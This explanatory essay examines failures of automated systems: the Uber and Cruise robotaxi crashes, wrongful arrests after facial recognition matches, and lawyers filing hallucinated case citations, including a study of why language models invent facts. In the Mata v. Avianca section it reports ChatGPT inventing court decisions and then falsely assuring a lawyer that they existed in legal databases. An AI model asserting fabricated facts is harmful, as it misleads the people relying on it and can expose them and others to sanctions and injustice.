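The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the decline in a human supervisor's attention when a system usually works. It cited studies of industrial monitoring, aviation and air traffic control, which found that people are worse at noticing failures when they are rare. Improving a system can therefore make its supervisor less useful. If the software makes half as many dangerous mistakes but the operator misses twice as large a share of them, the number of crashes stays the same.

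Watching a television show is more deliberate than losing concentration. The show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so Vasquez's attention did not simply fade during that trip. The term may still describe how she came to think watching a show was safe after dozens of trips on the same route. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, also applied it to Uber, arguing that the company had removed the second person because everything was going so well.

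Uber banned phones and could dismiss operators for using one while driving. However, supervisors rarely checked the camera footage, usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Many more probably went unnoticed. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed footage of Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

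The NTSB traced these lapses to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety but had no experience in doing so. According to *IEEE Spectrum*, staff relied on company values such as "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter". The division had a drug-testing policy but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. Investigators found no evidence that she was impaired.

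Arizona's oversight was also weak. The state did not require Uber to apply for permission to test with an operator in the car, and its committee on self-driving vehicles met only twice.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet away, but a brick pattern on the median looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

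The order of the causes is debatable. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching, so Vasquez's inattention was clearly one of them. But Uber had made her the main safeguard against a known weakness in its software. Operators often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, which is a strong reason not to rely on one person to do it.

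Uber settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018). A year later, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote in a one-page letter that she had found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part, but she did not explain why (Polk, 2019). She handled the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber. Her letter also warned that the video of the collision probably did not show accurately what happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

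Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

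| Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|
| A change of class erased an object's history | The software keeps all earlier positions |
| Pedestrians had no goal away from a crossing | They may have the goal of crossing the road |
| Emergency braking waited for a second | No wait |
| No hard braking merely to soften a crash | Hard braking even if a crash is unavoidable |
| Braking built up at no more than 5 m/s³ | Up to 20 m/s³ |
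| Volvo's emergency braking was off | It stays on |
| One operator | Two operators |
| Supervisors occasionally reviewed footage | A chime sounds when the driver looks away for several seconds, and a supervisor gets a report |

Some technical changes were under way before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that this version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the faults involved in the crash, but much weaker evidence that the software could handle situations its engineers had not yet studied.

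Uber also said that removing the one-second delay had not led to more unnecessary hard braking. But that was at 25 mph, where a car has fewer occasions to brake hard and needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 45 mph. At higher speeds, removing the delay could still cause the unnecessary braking that had worried Uber.

Uber created a separate safety department and expected to have a full safety management system by 2024. But in December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer.

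The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require and evaluate safety reports from everyone testing self-driving cars, and that Arizona approve testing plans in advance. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules, so other companies could still test as Uber had. The Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, now has the lowest robotaxi crash rate of any major US city, according to Archer's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (2026).

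### The Cruise accident of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her too and stopped, but then drove on with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that Cruise's car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Uber's car had been unable to do this. Cruise's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

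Further errors made this worse. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a camera on the car's left side the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked her after the impact.

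In both accidents, the software lost track of a person the sensors could still detect, and a wrong classification led to the wrong response. Uber's rules kept its car from braking when it should have, and Cruise's made a stopped car pull over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the car. The Cruise car had no operator on board to stop it, and a person who had just felt the car hit someone would probably have got out to look before driving on.

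Cruise also lost the trust of its regulators. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, not that it had dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

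## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a facial recognition search. They had received the search result ten months earlier and had time to check it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, describes his arrest as the first of its kind to become public.

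### How a search produces candidates

Police usually run a *one-to-many* search, which compares a face with every image in a large collection, called a gallery. A phone that recognises its owner makes only one comparison, with the owner's stored face. Michael King, a biometrics researcher whom Williams's lawyers hired as an expert, describes how one-to-many searches work in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023).

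1. The software finds the face in the image and adjusts its size and quality.
2. A learned model turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features.
3. The software compares this template with the template of each gallery image and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It lists the highest-scoring images in order. Some systems show only scores above a threshold, while others return a fixed number of images however low the scores are.

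As with the school gun detector, a match score is not the probability that the software is right. Florida police described one result as a "93% match" (News4JAX, 2026), but the man it pointed to, Robert Dillon, lived more than 300 miles from the crime and said he had never been to the town.

The number of false candidates grows with the gallery. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A search of 10 million faces then produces, on average,

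10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false candidates.

| Images in the gallery | False candidates at 1 error per million | At 1 error per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 49 million (Michigan, 2019) | 49 | 0.49 |
| 60 billion (Clearview AI) | 60,000 | 600 |

Suppose the search of 10 million faces also has a three-in-four chance of returning the culprit. It then returns an average of 10 false matches and 0.75 correct ones, so about 7% of the candidates are correct. If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong.

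A poor photograph lowers the scores of true matches towards those of strangers, so a threshold separates true matches from false ones less well.

### From a shop camera to a jail cell

On 2 October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's security contractor gave police five videos and three stills. The thief wore a baseball cap, the light was bad and he never looked straight at the camera.

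Five months later, Detroit police sent the stills to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst chose one and cropped it. King estimates that the face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Software suppliers had told him they could work with about 35 pixels between the eyes if the picture was otherwise good. Mugshots in one set of government tests averaged 113 pixels between the eyes.

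The analyst used two facial recognition programs to search about 49 million images, including driving licence and arrest photographs. The programs were each set to return either 243 candidates or none.

| Search | Candidates | Williams's position |
|---|---|---|
| Rank One program | 243 | Ninth, from an expired licence |
| NEC program | 243 | Absent |
| Separate FBI system | 0 | Absent |

Neither program returned his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery, so the searches gave little reason to suspect him. The analyst picked him from a list on which Rank One's program had ranked eight images above his, though Detroit officers later said that the computer had got it wrong.

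The examiner compared the two faces by eye. She recorded the quality of the still as "poor" and noted that the hairline, ears, eyebrows, jaw and overall face shape were obstructed or not visible. A supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it. The document sent back to Detroit carried a warning in bold type that the result was only a lead, but nobody in Detroit's crime intelligence unit compared the pictures again.

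#### The line-up

In July 2019 detectives showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to an employee of the security contractor. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen only the video. In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, Kovera (2023), a psychologist hired by Williams's lawyers, lists other problems with the procedure. The employee knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect, and she had a still from the video in front of her. The lead detective, who knew which photograph was the suspect's, stayed in the room. The employee took seven minutes to choose Williams, whereas accurate witnesses usually decide within seconds.

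A line-up is meant to test a suspicion that arose in some other way. Police normally place the suspect among "fillers", innocent people who look roughly like him. But the software had selected Williams from millions of images because he resembled the thief, and the fillers had not been selected this way. An innocent lookalike will usually be the closest match in such a line-up, so a witness who picks him is mostly repeating the search result.

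An experiment that Kovera cites gives a rough idea of how often people misidentify a face. Participants looked at a man standing in front of them and tried to find him among ten photographs. When his photograph was included, 66.9% chose it, and when it wasn't, 37.8% chose someone else's.

| | Wrong choices spread evenly | Wrong choices all fall on the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing him if guilty | 66.9% | 66.9% |
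| Chance of choosing him if innocent | 3.8% | 37.8% |
| Chance that he is guilty, once chosen | 48% | 9% |

The second column is an extreme case, and a real line-up would fall somewhere between the two columns. Even after a fair line-up, the suspect would be about as likely to be innocent as guilty.

#### The warrant and the settlement

The detective asked for an arrest warrant in August 2019. Williams's lawyers allege in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the detective did not tell the magistrate that the woman had never seen the thief in person, or that the search had missed Williams's current photograph. They also allege that the detective never checked where Williams was during the theft, and say that Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time.

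Two officers arrested Williams on 9 January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in an overcrowded cell. On 13 January the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The settlement of 28 June 2024 also changed the rules for its police. Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024) and the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* describe the main terms:

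- Police may not arrest anyone on a search result alone, or on a search result and a line-up held directly after it.
- They may not hold a line-up at all without independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
- The department audits every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant.

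A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The ban on immediate line-ups is the most important term, because it addresses the step that made a weak lead look like proof. Detroit's police told the television station WXYZ that they had created a facial recognition policy after Williams's arrest, but that general written policy did not prevent another wrongful arrest. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking after another false match, and held her for 11 hours. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that the department's searches fell from 136 in 2021 to 100 in 2023, and dropped considerably in 2024.

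### Fifteen known cases, and at least one more

The ACLU's latest count is 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States, given in the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that its lawyers filed for Dillon in July. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. News4JAX attributes a figure of more than two dozen to Dillon's lawyers, which contradicts their filing. The ACLU's figure is the easiest to check because the ACLU names the people arrested.

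The count of known wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches is probably too low. It omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested over a fraudulent cheque in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Cases can also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, in June 2021 for bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. She spent six months in jail, and her case became public only in April 2026. The count also cannot include people who never learn that police used facial recognition.

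Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, looked for common features in the first 14 cases. Most of the people were Black. At least seven arrests followed a line-up that the search had contaminated, and in other cases an officer confirmed the match only by comparing two pictures. Some suspects plainly looked different from the culprit. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police wanted. Four people lived far from the crime.

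#### Angela Lipps, 2025

Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, was babysitting four young children in July 2025 when US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud, but she said she had never been there.

The lead came from police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar fraud. Harshawn Ratanpal of MPR News reports that they had run suspects' fake identity cards through facial recognition software. PPC Land, a marketing news site, identifies the software as Clearview AI and reports that Clearview's gallery holds more than 60 billion images taken from websites and social media. The error rate would have to be below one in 60 billion comparisons for a search of that gallery to produce fewer than one false candidate on average.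 Many of the images show the same people, so the comparison with a gallery of licence photographs is rough.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said that his officers had taken further steps "independent of AI" to identify Lipps. The officers did not contact her before her arrest. A judge had approved the warrant. She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where she faced eight charges. FindLaw, a legal information site, notes that her attempt to contest extradition lengthened her detention.

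Lipps's lawyer produced bank records showing that she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. The case ended on Christmas Eve, after she had spent more than five months in custody (Reason, *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma*, 2026). Zibolski admitted in March 2026 that his department had made mistakes, although Ratanpal's and Reason's accounts differ on whether he apologised. In September Lipps sued the city and a detective for $10 million.

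The closest well-known British case involved a stop rather than an arrest. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's live system, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, wrongly matched Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station. Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, showed officers identity documents, but they held him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints. Lipps had to contest the same kind of error from a cell, while Thompson could do so immediately.

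### Why good test results did not prevent the arrests

Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of bias in programs that guess gender, gave good reason to suspect similar bias in face recognition software. But it did not test police searches, so it could not show how often they would return the wrong person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests recognition software from many companies, provided more direct evidence in December 2019, when it reported that false-match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European faces. King and his colleagues had found a similar pattern that April: pairs of different African-American people received higher similarity scores than pairs of different white people.

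Such a gap matters more in a large gallery. Suppose a million faces in the gallery belong to the same group as the person police are looking for. On average, those faces would produce one false candidate per search at a rate of one false match per million comparisons, and ten at a rate of ten per million.

The software has since improved. According to King, by 2023 the best programs had reached 99.99% accuracy under ideal conditions in NIST's searches of 12 million mugshots. In 2026, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reported that the top-ranked programs showed very small differences between demographic groups in NIST's latest tests.

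But police do not always use the top-ranked programs. The NEC program in Williams's case dated from about 2011. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office published test results for the software police used to search their national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white faces, 4% of Asian faces and 5.5% of Black faces.

The pictures differ too. A mugshot shows a well-lit face from the front, and King knew of no large test on images as small as the one from Shinola. NIST's report also warned that a system set to return a fixed number of candidates will give a false result for every person who is not in its gallery. Better ranking cannot prevent this, and better software could even make a contaminated line-up more dangerous, because the innocent people it finds will look more like the culprit.

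These problems affect everyone, and several people on the ACLU's list, including Dillon, are white. It is hard to tell how much of the racial imbalance among the known cases comes from the software, because the imbalance also depends on how often police search for Black suspects and whose photographs are in the galleries. A list of 15 people is too short to separate these causes.

### The police case and the critics' reply

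Police value these searches most when a camera has recorded a crime and nobody knows the culprit. New York's police department said that its detectives requested 7,024 searches in 2018, which produced 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests, or about one arrest for every seven requests. These figures are for arrests, not convictions, and the department did not show how many of these people its detectives would have found anyway. The department has disputed that it makes false arrests from matches, according to Biometric Update, but its officers' arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025 makes this hard to accept.

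The Metropolitan Police has published more useful figures for its live cameras, because they include false alerts. It reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten were for Black people. The figures are good evidence for that use of the technology, but little evidence about searches like the one in Detroit. Comparing a face with a watchlist of thousands creates far fewer chances for error than comparing it with a gallery of 49 million, and the live cameras get a better view than most shop cameras do.

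American police chiefs mostly blame the investigators. James Craig, who led Detroit's police at the time of Williams's arrest, called the investigation "clearly sloppy". He also said that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify people 96% of the time. A list of 25 candidates that includes the culprit is also 96% wrong but still useful, though critics quote Craig's figure as an admission that the software is bad. Orlando Weekly quotes Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, as saying that he would probably throw out an officer whose only grounds for arrest were a facial recognition hit.

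Waters's own office ran the search that led to Dillon's arrest. It also arrested Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Yu and Wessler argue that warnings and policies have repeatedly failed, and the record supports them. Michigan's warning was in bold type, and the written policies in Jacksonville Beach and Florence both treated results as leads only. Officers could believe they had complied because they had carried out a further check, but that check also relied on resemblance.

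More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition. A narrower remedy is to require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance. Lipps's bank records would have cleared her before she was arrested. In Dillon's case, police already had results from a search of licence-plate readers, which had found no trace of his vehicles near the restaurant, and a witness had called the culprit a regular customer. Under such a rule, police would have to leave thefts unsolved when the only evidence is a face on a video.

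American courts have begun to set a minimum standard of evidence for arrests that follow a facial recognition search. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Detroit's settlement is stricter, since a line-up held directly after a search does not count as corroboration.

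## Court filings with invented citations

In 2023 a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether court decisions it had invented for him were real. His mistake was similar to the one in Robert Williams's case, where the line-up mostly repeated the facial recognition result it should have tested. The lawyer's case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was the first of its kind to attract wide publicity. By November 2026 a public database listed 2,334 court cases involving invented material.

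ChatGPT runs on a language model, which is trained to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from such a model a *hallucination*.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had always practised in state courts and knew little about the subject, so he used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions.

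According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them.

One invented case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court. It named three real judges, one of whom belonged to a different court. The text began with a claim over the death of George Varghese and then switched to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The docket number and the citation (the volume and page where a decision appears) belonged to other cases, and several of the decisions cited in *Varghese*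 did not exist.

Schwartz testified that he had searched for the full text of *Varghese* but could not find it. He assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get, and told the judge, "I just never thought it could be made up." He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case was real and could be found in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. This answer could not verify the case, because it came from the same model and not from either database.

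In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, and then filed excerpts that Schwartz had obtained from ChatGPT. The lawyers did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May.

On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as an author, enclosing the invented opinion, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper. He punished the lawyers for failing to check its output and for standing by the cases afterwards, and suggested that confessing early would have made a large difference. On the same day he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

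### Why language models invent cases

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a huge collection of text. A good model rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but it can't infer a birthday this way because nothing in a person's name reveals the date. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

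They compare two tasks, producing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. For a model fresh from pretraining, they prove that

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ.

The judging task uses an equal mixture of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and it is usually small after pretraining. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model judges a proposed date with an error rate of about 1/2. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the bound is about 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, minus δ. A model that gives a date anyway will nearly always be wrong.

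The share of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how often a model will make such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Similarly, if one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings was of a species seen only that once, there are probably many species still to see, and the next bird has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species.

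Legal citations seem to have the same weakness. They follow strict patterns, so a model can easily produce a realistic case name, court and volume number. But the page on which a decision appears is as arbitrary as a birthday, and most decisions are mentioned in few texts. The model that produced *Varghese* seems to have learned the form of a citation but not the facts.

Invention is still avoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never invent anything. Post-training, the second stage of training, could teach a model to give that answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so even a wild guess raises the model's expected score.

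Suppose the test instead subtracts *k* points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns, on average,

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). This is the rule for showing a risky photo label again, with a right answer worth one point and a wrong one costing *k*. To make it worthwhile to answer only above a confidence of *t*, the test should set *k* at *t*/(1 − *t*).

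| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Answer only above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One declines the other 30, while the other guesses and gets three right and 27 wrong. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that guesses scores higher, by 73 points to 70. A penalty of three points per wrong answer lowers its score to −8. A developer who chose between the models using the first scoring method would pick the one more likely to invent a case.

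Some newer tests measure whether a model declines to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong answers rather than refusals. In June, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 28% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. In November, Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reported a much lower rate for a Google model on an updated version of the test.

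A low fabrication rate can reflect caution as well as knowledge. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that only two of the 26 models ever declined to supply a reference. One of these, Claude Opus 4.8, had the lowest fabrication rate but answered only about half the time. This is a good trade for legal research, because an invented citation can harm a lawyer much more than a missing one, which only takes up time.

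### Tests of legal research tools

Legal research tools usually search a database for real documents and pass them to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. Suppliers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and in 2023 LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) tested that kind of claim on more than 200 legal questions. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. Besides invented cases, these rates include answers that cited a real source for something it did not support, an error that search does much less to prevent.

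The study tested products from 2024, and later results are better, though they measure different things. In a 2025 experiment by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, law students who used Vincent AI, a tool that searches case law, produced about as many hallucinations as students who worked without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without a case law search produced more. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers on about 200 research questions. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The makers of Westlaw and Lexis, which many lawyers use, did not take part, so the result is little evidence of how those two products perform.

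Evidence from outside law is mixed. A Stanford group found that the newest models hardly ever invent references, according to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gives more verifiable references at higher reasoning effort. But 張 (2026), in *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎*, cites research from February 2026 in which the best model still hallucinated 30.2% of the time with web search on. The results probably differ because the studies used different questions and models. In the biomedical study, performance varied about tenfold between models, and the smallest model from each developer did worst. A person using a small free chatbot may therefore get far worse references than the best test results suggest.

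Checking that a case exists no longer requires a language model or a paid subscription. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags any it cannot find, as it would have done with *Varghese*. The service cannot tell whether a real case supports the argument or has since been overturned, or whether the argument is sound. Harvey, a legal AI company, tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points unnecessarily.

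### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting cases in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Newsroom America reports that a different tracker listed a case in which the lawyer had denied using AI.

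The first count below comes from Willison (2025) and the second from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The last two come from Vaquill, a legal data company, and from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
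| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The total can only grow, so the number of new decisions is more informative. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports that new decisions in the United States rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025, and had reached 668 for 2026 by 27 July. Langham expected the sharp rise to continue, but Robert's later figures show a decline, with 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

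Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if they cover the whole database. The database had 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so about a quarter of the older cases were added later. If a quarter of the cases from the third quarter of 2026 were still missing, the true number would be about 500 and there would have been no fall. A quarter is probably too high, because Charlotin had already had almost two months to find them, but it is too early to be sure of the trend.

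British figures show no sign of a decline. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker listed 76 cases in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). It includes suspected cases, and some of the cases added since September may be old.

Of the 1,492 American cases that Vaquill counted in October, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher whom Willison quotes, points out that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and so depend on free or cheap AI tools. They are also less able than lawyers to recognise a bad citation.

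#### How cases can rise while error rates fall

The number of recorded cases also depends on how many people use AI, how many check its output and how many mistakes courts notice. The following figures are invented.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 10% | 2% |
| Of these, filed without a check | 20% | 30% |
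| Of these, noticed in a court decision | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 300 |

The error rate falls by four-fifths, but the number of cases grows sixfold. AI use has spread among lawyers. In a Law360 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawyers may also check less as the tools improve, for the same reason that Uber's test driver stopped watching the road. But courts know what to look for. A fall in recorded cases, if it lasts, would mean that better models and more checking had outweighed the growth in use, unless judges had stopped writing about the problem.

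Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compared an earlier count of 955 American cases with about 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, and found one documented hallucination per 41,000 lawsuits. Clio sells software to lawyers, but it acknowledges that many hallucinations go unnoticed. The 40 million lawsuits include ones in which nobody used AI. Charlotin doesn't think the number of cases is large, all things considered.

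### Heavier penalties and a court's own order

The largest penalty in Vaquill's count of American lawyers' cases is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The filings contained 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations, according to Voss. After the problem emerged, the lawyers' side deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported, which the court called a cover-up. In June 2026, a federal appeals court in *Lnu v. Blanche* fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

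Such penalties are unusual. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. Several courts have said, as Castel did, that honesty after the invented citations were discovered would have reduced the punishment. This gives lawyers a reason to confess, but the growth in cases since 2023 suggests that the penalties have not led enough of them to check their citations before filing.

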